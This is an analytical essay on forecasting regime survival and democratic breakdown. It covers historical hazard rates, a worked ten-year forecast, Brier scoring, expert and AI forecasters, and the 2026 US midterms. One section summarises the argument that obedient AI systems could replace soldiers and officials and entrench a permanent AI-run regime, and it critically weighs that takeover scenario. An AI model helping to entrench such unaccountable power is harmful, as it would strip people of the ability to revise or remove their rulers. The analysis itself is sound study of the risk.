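A constant hazard means that a regime is as likely to fall in its first year as in its hundredth. Scheffer, van Nes and colleagues tested that assumption with a survival analysis of premodern states in *The vulnerability of aging states* (2023). They found that a state's risk of ending rose steeply over roughly its first two centuries and then leveled off.

Washington State University's *Aging societies more vulnerable to collapse* (2023) puts the number of states at 324 and compares the pattern with human aging. A person's risk of dying doubles every six or seven years, so hardly anyone lives much past 100. But the risk for states stopped rising, so a few lasted far longer than the rest. The pattern was similar in Europe, the early Americas and China, where few dynasties lasted more than about 300 years.

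Scheffer and colleagues suggest that environmental damage, growing inequality, increasing complexity and institutions that enrich a few people gradually make a state less able to recover from shocks. A drought that a young state would survive could then bring down an old one. Resilience's *States have a shelf life of about 200 years* (2024) describes one case that fits, the Pueblo societies of what is now the American Southwest, which went through crises around AD 700, 890, 1145 and 1285 and recovered more slowly each time. But Scheffer told Resource, in *Civilisations have a 200-year average lifespan* (2023), that the data needed to test this idea don't exist for most premodern states.

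Discover's *The fall of empires as an exponential distribution* reports an earlier study that found no aging. Samuel Arbesman analyzed about 40 ancient empires, which lasted 220 years on average, and found that their risk of ending was the same at every age. Scheffer and colleagues had many more cases. They also found the same pattern among 291 societies in Seshat as in their main dataset, but this is weaker confirmation than it seems because the main dataset drew partly on Seshat.

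The bigger difficulty is deciding when a state has ended. *The Mortality of States (MOROS) Dataset* (Kemp, 2024) counts three kinds of ending in its main dataset: a full collapse, a change of dynasty or a change of political form, such as Rome's move from republic to empire. Kemp calls the dates rough and the dataset provisional. The dataset also omits 30 candidates because their dates or their status as states were too uncertain. These include the Papal States and the Venetian Empire, which both lasted for many centuries, so the dataset may contain too few long-lived states.

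The dataset may also contain too few short-lived states. A kingdom that fell after ten years in 1500 BC probably left little trace, and its absence would make young states look safer than they were. Selection could also explain why the risk of collapse levels off after two centuries. If some states are sturdier than others, the fragile ones fall first, and the average risk among the survivors can stay flat even while each survivor is getting weaker.

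Censoring matters here too. Resource reports that the study excluded recent states, partly because they still exist. If a state founded in 1700 could enter the list only if it fell before 1800, the list would make states from that period look short-lived. This affects only the last few centuries of a record covering almost four thousand years, but keeping surviving states as censored cases would avoid the problem.

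A forecaster shouldn't apply this curve directly to a modern regime. Premodern states lasted about 200 years on average, while modern autocratic regimes lasted a median of 14. Premodern states were also safest when young, but *Cliophysics*, a study of African countries, found that in some of them the risk was high for new regimes, then fell, and later rose again. In Treisman's models, democracies with little experience of democracy are also at greater risk.

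The long record is more useful for checking claims that a regime would last forever. *Cliopatria*, a 2025 dataset of political entities since 3400 BC, includes nearly 700 large entities that lasted at least 50 years. Most of them survived for only a few centuries, and the largest lasted no longer than the others. Size and military power have not protected states indefinitely, although none of these states had AI.

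### Another century for a 77-year-old regime

If a regime as old as China's has a constant hazard of 2% a year, the rate for monarchies in Geddes and colleagues' data, its chance of lasting another 100 years is 0.98^100, or about 13% (14% with the Poisson formula). A new regime would have the same chance, because a constant hazard doesn't depend on the regime's age.

The astrophysicist J. Richard Gott proposed the rule applied earlier to the 200-year-old trend toward democracy. It assumes that we are equally likely to be observing a regime at any point in its life. Under this rule, a regime's chance of surviving another *t* years is age/(age + *t*), so a 77-year-old regime has a 77/177, or 44%, chance of lasting another century.

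Gott's rule implies that a regime's annual risk of ending falls with age, from about 1.3% at 77 years to 0.6% at 177, because each year of survival counts as evidence that the regime is sturdy. A one-year-old regime would have only a 1% chance of lasting another century.

| Assumption | 10 more years | 100 more years | 1,000 more years |
|---|---|---|---|
| Constant hazard of 2% | 82% | 13% | 1 in 600 million |
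| Constant hazard of 0.45%, from Arbesman's empires | 96% | 63% | 1% |
| Gott's rule | 89% | 44% | 7% |

The choice of assumption changes a ten-year estimate by at most 14 percentage points, but over a thousand years the highest estimate is about 40 million times the lowest. Data on modern regimes can't show which assumption is right over that span, because none of those regimes is that old.

Each assumption can also fail. A constant 2% hazard ignores the possibility that this regime is unusually strong. Gott's rule ignores everything known about the regime except its age, and it misleads if people are asking about the regime because it is in trouble. If modern regimes age as premodern states did, the hazard would keep rising for another 120 years, and if it was already 2%, the chance of survival would be lower than the constant-hazard figure. For a century-long forecast, a range from 13%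 to 44% reflects the uncertainty better than a single number.

### The argument that AI could make a regime permanent

All of these rates come from regimes run by people. According to the overview *Stable totalitarianism*, totalitarian states have typically fallen to war, resistance or failed succession. In a 2005 Econlib post, the economist Bryan Caplan asked whether such states were short-lived inherently or by accident. Hitler's regime lasted less than 13 years because Germany lost a war, and the Soviet and Chinese regimes became less brutal after Stalin and Mao died.

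Lukas Finnveden, Jess Riedel and Carl Shulman argue in *AGI and Lock-in* that AI able to do all the mental work people do could remove these reasons regimes end. A ruler's successor may have different aims, but a regime could give its aims to AI systems that don't grow old. Aims also drift as each generation reinterprets them, but software can be copied exactly, so the regime could keep the original AI system and use it to check later versions. Revolts succeed when soldiers and officials refuse orders, and obedient AI systems could take over their jobs.

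War is harder to rule out. The argument therefore depends on an institution so dominant that no rival could overthrow it, for example because most of the world's economic and military powers had agreed to create it. Finnveden and colleagues conclude that such an institution could pursue the same aims for millions of years. They argue that this is feasible, not that it is likely. *What is lock-in?*, a collection of definitions, includes Riedel's version of the end state, in which a single AI-run authority with unchanging values governs the world.

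Caplan had already estimated the probability of a similar outcome in Econlib (2008), giving a 5% chance that a world totalitarian government would emerge within the next thousand years and last at least a thousand years. Even if such a government were certain to emerge, a 5% chance of lasting that long would require an average hazard of no more than 0.3% a year, about a seventh of the rate for modern monarchies. If its chance of emerging were only 20%, the hazard would have to be below 0.14% a year. Caplan acknowledged that the estimate involved guesswork, and it can't be checked against past cases because there has never been a world government.

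One objection is that removing the best-known causes of a regime's collapse leaves the others. Suppose a regime has a 2% chance of collapsing each year, with 0.5 percentage points each from war, revolt, succession and all other causes combined. If AI removes revolt and succession, the regime has a 37% chance of lasting another century but only about a 1 in 23,000 chance of lasting a thousand years. If AI also removes war, the chances are 61% and 0.7%. AI could also add new causes, such as a software fault or a rival who gains control of the systems.

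The regime would also have to want permanence and agree on what to preserve. Rulers disagree with their allies and change their minds, and they might hesitate to give a machine instructions that nobody could later revise. The argument also depends on AI systems reliably doing what their rulers intended. Finnveden and colleagues' proposal to check new systems against old ones helps only if the original system was reliable.

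Existing evidence gives the argument little direct support. Frantz and colleagues found that increasing digital repression had almost no effect on a given dictatorship's survival, though the tools they studied were far weaker than the AI in this argument. *Weak point in most important century*, by a writer who had argued that AI could make societies stable for billions of years, concedes that the main discussion of the idea was "pretty hand-wavy". Torges's 23% estimate for extreme power concentration doesn't help either, because Torges includes much of the durability in the definition of the event instead of estimating it separately.

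A forecaster can allow for the argument with the same weighted average as before, now weighted by the probability that AI removes what usually ends regimes. Suppose that probability is 10% and the regime is certain to survive in that case. The chance of another century then rises from 13% to 22%. The chance of another thousand years rises from almost nothing to 10%, and changing the annual hazard from 2% to 3% or 1% would not visibly change that figure.

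However, it is generous to assume that survival is certain. To have an even chance of lasting a million years, a regime would need an average hazard of about 1 in 1.4 million a year. Even if a regime had already survived for 5,000 years, the rule of three would still allow a hazard of up to 0.06% a year, more than 800 times the hazard needed.

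## A worked forecast, and how to score it

Suppose the question is whether a rich, long-established electoral democracy will stop being a democracy within ten years. It resolves as yes if V-Dem classes the country as an autocracy for any year from 2027 to 2036, in the first data release that covers that year. A breakdown counts whether or not AI caused it.

### Two historical rates

The broadest reasonable reference class is every democracy in V-Dem's data from 2000 to 2018. Treisman counts 40 breakdowns among them but doesn't say how many democracies there were in a typical year. V-Dem classed 56% of about 179 countries as democracies in 2010 and 52% in 2020, so the number was between 93 and 100. Assuming 95 gives 1,805 country-years over the 19 years, a breakdown rate of 2.2% a year, and a ten-year risk of 20%. The ten-year risk would be 21% with 90 democracies and 19% with 100, so a small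 error in the count hardly changes it.

Treisman's survival model gives a much lower figure, 0.07% a year or 0.7% over ten years, for a country with America's income and political history.

To pool the two probabilities, the forecaster converts 20% to odds of 0.25 and 0.7% to odds of 0.00705. The square root of their product is odds of 0.042, or a probability of 4.0%.

### Do the two rates deserve equal weight?

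The historical record supports the model. In the count by Skeptonomics, democracies more than 50 years old have gone 1,076 country-years without a failure. At the 2.2% annual rate for all democracies, there should have been about 24. Those years aren't independent, but even if they contained only as much information as 100 independent ones, the chance of seeing no failures would be about 11%. The 2.2% rate is therefore very probably too high for an old democracy, at least under the conditions of the past century. The model already uses the failures of poor, young democracies and adjusts for their poverty and youth, so averaging its estimate with the 2.2% rate partly undoes that adjustment.

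The best argument for keeping the higher rate is that the model could be badly wrong. A simpler version predicted 19 breakdowns in V-Dem's data when there were 40. Doubling the 0.07% to make up for this would raise the pooled estimate from 4.0% to 5.6%.

Recent American experience also supports the higher rate. Nord and colleagues put American democracy back at its 1965 level. They call the speed of the decline unprecedented in modern history, but they must mean this in a narrower sense, since V-Dem's own data contain 35 larger one-year falls. Pew Research Center (2026) reports that Freedom House and the Economist Intelligence Unit recorded a decline in 2025 too. A model that assigns such a country almost no risk has probably missed something, and the higher rate is a crude allowance for whatever that is.

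The pooled estimate falls to 1.7% if the model gets three-quarters of the weight, and rises to 9.3% if the rate for all democracies does. Equal weights are somewhat pessimistic if history is the only guide, but they are defensible because the model may be faulty. The resulting 4% is also within Skeptonomics' range of 2% to 10% a decade.

For the United States, the forecaster could replace the 0.7% with the 2.5% that allows for the country's recent decline. The pooled estimate would then be 7.4%. But the decline was already one of the reasons for giving the higher rate so much weight, so the replacement counts some of the evidence twice.

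### Adding the effect of AI

The next step is to mix the historical risk with the risk under new conditions. Suppose there is a 30% chance that AI removes whatever has protected rich democracies, and a 15% risk of breakdown over the decade if it does:

0.7 × 4.0% + 0.3 × 15% = 7.3%

Both AI inputs are illustrative and don't come from any dataset, so readers can substitute their own. The table shows the result for three values of the chance that AI creates new conditions and the three ways of weighting the historical rates.

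| Chance of new conditions | Model gets three-quarters (1.7%) | Equal weights (4.0%) | All democracies get three-quarters (9.3%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 3.0% | 5.1% | 9.9% |
| 30% | 5.7% | 7.3% | 11% |
| 50% | 8.3% | 9.5% | 12% |

With equal weights, raising the chance of new conditions from 10% to 50% nearly doubles the forecast. The 15% risk under new conditions matters even more, because it could be wrong by a larger factor. The central forecast would be 4.3% if that risk were 5%, and 15% if it were 40%.

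Of the 7.3 percentage points, 4.5 come from the scenario in which AI changes the conditions. More than half of the forecast therefore depends on two guesses, however carefully the forecaster counted the breakdowns.

### Reporting the range and the reasons

A forecaster who publishes only "7%" hides all of this. A fuller version might read:

> There is a 7% chance, with a plausible range of 3% to 12%, that V-Dem will class this country as an autocracy for at least one year from 2027 to 2036. Historical rates suggest about 4%, a compromise between 20% for all democracies and 0.7% for rich, old ones. The forecast is higher because it assumes a 30% chance that AI removes the usual protections, which would raise the risk to 15%. Evidence that soldiers and officials remain hard to replace would lower the forecast.

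This range comes from varying the weights and the chance of new conditions. It isn't a confidence interval, and it would be wider if the 15% varied too.

The forecast should also change with time. A risk of 7.3% over ten years is about 0.76% a year if it stays constant, so after five years without a breakdown the risk for the remaining five would be 3.7%. But if most of the danger from AI lies in the later years, the forecast should fall more slowly and could even rise.

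Other published forecasts for the United States are much higher. A forum post, *Prediction markets & many experts think authoritarian capture of the US looks distinctly possible* (2025), lists a Metaculus forecast of a 25% chance that the country won't be a democracy by 2030. According to the post, many of the forecasts it collects have imperfect resolution criteria.

*A Partial Democratic Rebound?* (2026) reports the results of a July survey in which Bright Line Watch, a group of political scientists who have monitored American democracy since 2017, asked 568 experts about the American political system in 2032. On average, the experts gave a 27% probability to a system with unfair elections and weak checks on power, and 8% to one whose leaders can't be voted out.

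Those add up to 35%, but that isn't the risk of breakdown by V-Dem's standard, because many of the experts were evidently using a stricter one. In the same survey, 41% of them said that the United States already had unfair elections and weak checks, while V-Dem still classed it as an electoral democracy for 2025.

### Scoring a forecast of a rare event

Lower Brier scores are better. If no breakdown occurs, a forecast of 7% scores 0.07², or 0.005. If one does, it scores 0.93², or 0.865. A rival's forecast of 2% would score 0.0004 or 0.960. If 7% is exactly right, the rival's forecast is worse but still has a 93% chance of getting the better score.

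The Brier score is reliable only over many questions. Suppose one forecaster always says 7% and another always says 2%. The first scores better if more than 4.5% of the events happen, because 4.5% is the midpoint between the two forecasts. If the true rate is 7%, it takes about 280 independent questions to give the first forecaster a 95% chance of scoring better. It takes nearly 800 to distinguish 7% from 4%, which would show whether the adjustment for AI had helped.

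There are nowhere near 800 rich, old democracies, and their fates aren't independent. If every pair of outcomes has a correlation of *r*, then *n* questions carry about as much information as

*n* / (1 + (*n* − 1) × *r*)

independent ones. With a correlation of 0.1, forecasts for 50 countries are worth about 8.5 independent questions. Adding more countries barely helps, because the total can never exceed 1/*r*, or 10. A single AI shock that reached every country at once could make the correlation much higher than that.

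Nobody will be able to judge this forecast by its outcome alone, but people can score the forecaster's record on smaller, more frequent events, such as a government defying a court order or a losing candidate refusing to concede. A bad record on those events is a reason to doubt the forecaster's view of breakdown, though a good record doesn't prove it right.

Any such record needs a suitable benchmark. Always answering 50% scores 0.25, which is easy to beat when most events are unlikely. If 22% of a set of events happen, answering 22% every time scores 0.22 × 0.78, or about 0.17.

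### Experts' record on damage to American democracy

In *The Accuracy of Expert Forecasts of Negative Democratic Events*, Little checked forecasts that Bright Line Watch had collected in earlier surveys. The sample contained 69 possible events that would be bad for democracy and whose outcomes were known, with an average of 254 expert forecasts per event. One possible event was an election dispute leading to violence that killed more than ten people. The experts gave the events an average probability of 45%, but 22% of them happened.

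| Forecast | Average squared error |
|---|---|
| Always 50% | 0.25 |
| Individual experts | 0.20 |
| Individual experts, corrected for pessimism | 0.14 |
| Median of the experts | 0.17 |
| Median, corrected for pessimism | 0.10 |

Little compares these scores with 0.25, the score for always answering 50%. Always answering 22%, the base rate, would have scored 0.17. The typical expert did worse than that, and the median expert only matched it. This is a demanding comparison because nobody knew the 22% in advance, but it suggests that the experts' individual raw probabilities added little to a good base rate.

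The corrected median does much better, though probably by less than the table suggests. Little fitted the correction to the same 69 events and then scored it on them, so it would probably do less well on new ones.

The experts were still good at ranking the events by likelihood. Of the 16 events with a median forecast above 75%, 13 happened. Of the 40 with a median below 50%, only one did, the indictment of Hunter Biden by the end of 2023. By subtraction, about one of the 13 in between happened. A median of 60% from this group was therefore much closer to "unlikely" than to "more likely than not". The correction therefore cuts the forecast that the Senate's parliamentarian would be removed by June 2025 from 50% to 14%.

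The experts' pessimism was smaller in absolute terms at low probabilities, where most forecasts of regime breakdown belong. When individual experts gave an event less than a 10% chance, their forecasts averaged 5% and the events happened 3% of the time.

Specialists in American politics were more accurate than other political scientists, but they still overstated the risks by almost 20 percentage points. The quarter of experts who rated American democracy lowest did only slightly better than chance.

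The 69 events also amount to fewer than 69 independent tests. In October 2024, experts gave a set of events an average probability of 44%, but 11% happened. Many of these events probably depended on Donald Trump losing the election and disputing the result, and he won. Little acknowledges that the outcomes were almost certainly correlated, but points out that the experts were too pessimistic in all four surveys. He had already suspected that democracy raters were becoming more pessimistic. The result fits that suspicion, but it doesn't test whether their pessimism has increased.

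### The Democracy Threat Index

In December 2025, Bright Line Watch and Metaculus launched the U.S. Democracy Threat Index, an ongoing set of forecasts of this kind. Metaculus's announcement, *U.S. Democracy Threat Index*, describes 39 questions in six areas, including elections, civil liberties and the rule of law. Each is about whether a specific event will happen within a two-year period, currently 2025–2026 or 2027–2028. The index is the average probability across the questions, and the most accurate forecasters share $10,000 in prizes.

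Bright Line Watch matches the questions to democratic principles it already tracked. For the principle that losing politicians concede, for example, one question is whether two or more major-party candidates for governor or senator in competitive races will refuse to concede. Others are whether the government will transfer a current or former citizen to a foreign prison, or direct federal law enforcement not to enforce a court order.

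An index value of 39% means that forecasters expect about 15 of the 39 events, not that democracy has a 39% chance of ending. Every question counts equally, so a lack of debates in three competitive races adds as much to the index as a suspension of habeas corpus, the right to challenge detention in court. Most of the questions are also about attempts, which often fail. In the July survey, experts estimated that if a losing candidate for governor or senator refused to concede in 2026, there was a 27% chance that the loser, or nobody, would be sworn in by the end of January. Multiplying this by their corrected 14% chance of two or more refusals gives a risk of only about 4%.

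Astral Codex Ten's *The Metaculus Democracy Threat Index* praises the index for being open and hard for a few biased experts to sway, but raises a concern about who chooses the questions. Two of the questions are about official favors after someone spends money on a group or cryptocurrency linked to the president. So far, people associate selling favors through a cryptocurrency with Republicans. The post objects that an outsider can't tell whether Bright Line Watch searched equally hard for forms of corruption associated with Democrats, though it doesn't accuse Bright Line Watch of bias.

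A more serious problem with the historical figures is that Bright Line Watch wrote the questions in 2025, and Metaculus then filled in answers for 2021 to 2024 "to provide base rates". People choosing questions in 2025 would naturally have picked threats that were new or in the news, and may have avoided ones that had already happened. The earlier periods would then look calmer even if nothing had changed. This is the same mistake as choosing a reference class after seeing the outcomes, so forecasters shouldn't use these figures as base rates.

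Astral Codex Ten treats the forecasts for 2027–2028 as more reliable. The expected value of the index for that period fell from 47% in late 2025 to 39%. The questions stayed the same, so biased question selection can't easily explain the fall. Selection should also matter less over time, because nobody in 2025 could tailor questions to the scandals of 2035.

### Human and AI forecasts of the same events

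By the July 2026 report, 11 (30%) of the 37 events still tracked for 2025–2026 had occurred. Four of the 11 happened before the index began. The five events that Metaculus forecasters thought most likely all happened, as did two they had given a 13% and a 7% chance.

It was too early to score anyone on the full set of questions. A question can resolve as yes as soon as the event happens, but it normally can't resolve as no until the period ends on December 31. A score based only on the questions resolved by July would cover almost only events that happened, and would reward whoever gave the highest probabilities.

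Bright Line Watch compared the Metaculus forecasts with those of three AI systems, Mantic, Preseen and FutureSearch, all of which had placed in the top ten of Metaculus tournaments with hundreds of entrants. The forecasts were made up to two months apart, so the later forecasters had slightly more news to work with.

For 2025–2026, the correlation between the forecasts of human forecasters on Metaculus and the median AI forecast was only 0.30. Much of the disagreement was about whether something had already happened. Metaculus forecasters gave a 7% chance that a senior military leader would join an election campaign soon after active duty. Two AI systems, Preseen and FutureSearch, gave 100% and 99%, because both had found that Nancy Lacore, a recently retired vice admiral, was running for Congress. FutureSearch also found a government contract that settled another question, which Metaculus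 forecasters had put at 13%.

These successes came more from research than from forecasting, and the same habit also produced mistakes. Preseen gave a 98% chance that a state would lose its law against lawsuits meant to silence critics, while Metaculus forecasters gave 3%. Bright Line Watch judged the evidence too weak to resolve the question. The rules caused trouble for people too. Metaculus annulled a question about mergers because the wording misdescribed how the government reviews them, and it mistakenly resolved another, on military deployments in cities, before annulling and relaunching it.

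For 2027–2028, which had not yet begun, the correlation rose to 0.88. Some of that agreement was easy to reach because both groups expected events from 2025–2026 to recur. Among questions that hadn't already resolved as yes, the correlation was 0.65.

The AI systems also disagreed with each other about reference classes. To estimate how likely the Justice Department was to investigate the president's opponents, they could use its record since Watergate, which covers many more years, or its record in 2025 and 2026, when the president was the same.

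Skilled forecasters can share the experts' pessimism. Bright Line Watch's *The Persistence of Diminished Democracy in a Second Trump Presidency* (2026) reports that Metaculus forecasters expected experts to rate American democracy at 50 out of 100 at the end of 2025, and Mantic's forecast was 52. The experts rated it at 60, then at 56 after American forces captured Venezuela's president in January. Both forecasts were too low on either figure, though this is only one question.

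### The November 2026 midterms

The clearest disagreement about the midterms was over concessions. Metaculus forecasters gave a 17% chance that two or more losing candidates for governor or senator in competitive races would refuse to concede, while the AI systems' estimates ranged from 26% to 42%.

Different base rates could produce a gap of that size. Bright Line Watch's *Concessions and non-concessions in the 2020 and 2022 elections for Congress* found that 11% of losing major-party candidates refused to concede in 2020 and 4% in 2022, or 8% overall. If there are 20 competitive races and each loser decides independently, the chance of at least two refusals is 19% at the 2022 rate and 48% at the overall rate. Neither rate fits exactly, because most of the candidates ran for the House and many weren't in close races. Refusals probably also cluster, since candidates follow the example of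 party leaders. According to Metaculus, the event didn't happen in 2021–2022 or 2023–2024.

The evidence after the election leaned toward no. Political Wire's *Election Deniers Not Contesting Their Massive Losses* (2026) quoted a Wired report that candidates who had predicted a rigged vote appeared to be accepting defeat. A week later, Political Wire's *The Concession Call Is No Longer a Given* (2026) quoted the New York Times as suggesting that failures to concede might be more frequent than ever. But the Times was describing races of every kind, and it included candidates who had only skipped the customary call or speech.

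Alaska's Senate race was the most prominent doubtful case. Hanson (2026) reports in *Dan Sullivan Concedes Alaska Senate Race While Citing Election Probes* that the Republican incumbent didn't concede until the day after the state certified his defeat in late November. He accepted the result but pointed to investigations that were still open. If he had refused, he would have counted as one of the two candidates needed for the question to resolve yes.

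The period runs to the end of December, so the answer was still provisional early that month. The table gives each forecaster's Brier score for both outcomes.

| Forecaster | Chance of two or more refusals | Score if no | Score if yes |
|---|---|---|---|
| Experts' median, corrected for pessimism | 14% | 0.02 | 0.74 |
| Metaculus forecasters | 17% | 0.03 | 0.69 |
| Preseen | 26% | 0.07 | 0.55 |
| FutureSearch | 37% | 0.14 | 0.40 |
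| Mantic | 42% | 0.18 | 0.34 |

If the answer is no, the people will have beaten all three AI systems on this question. That would be weak evidence that the people are better forecasters, because every forecast in the table put the probability of a yes below 50%, and someone who answered zero without thinking would have beaten both the people and the AI systems.

The forecasters agreed much more closely about the risk that officials would block or remove a party's nominee from the ballot, which they put at 2% to 5%. They also thought it very unlikely that anyone would block certification over claims of fraud or foreign interference. *The Midterm Election Strengthened Democracy and Showed the Limits of Subversion Tactics* (2026), from the Center for American Progress, a liberal think tank, describes failed attempts to subvert the election. That is broadly consistent with the low forecasts,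 but an assessment of the whole election isn't enough to resolve questions about particular ballots or certifications.

Langfitt (2026), in *American democracy was a big winner in the midterms*, reports that political scientists were pleased with how the election went and counted democracy among the winners. A sound election in 2026 should lower the ten-year estimate only a little, because a breakdown in any one year was always unlikely. But V-Dem's next release will be more informative than usual, because its ratings of election fraud and similar items will for the first time cover a national election held during Trump's second term.
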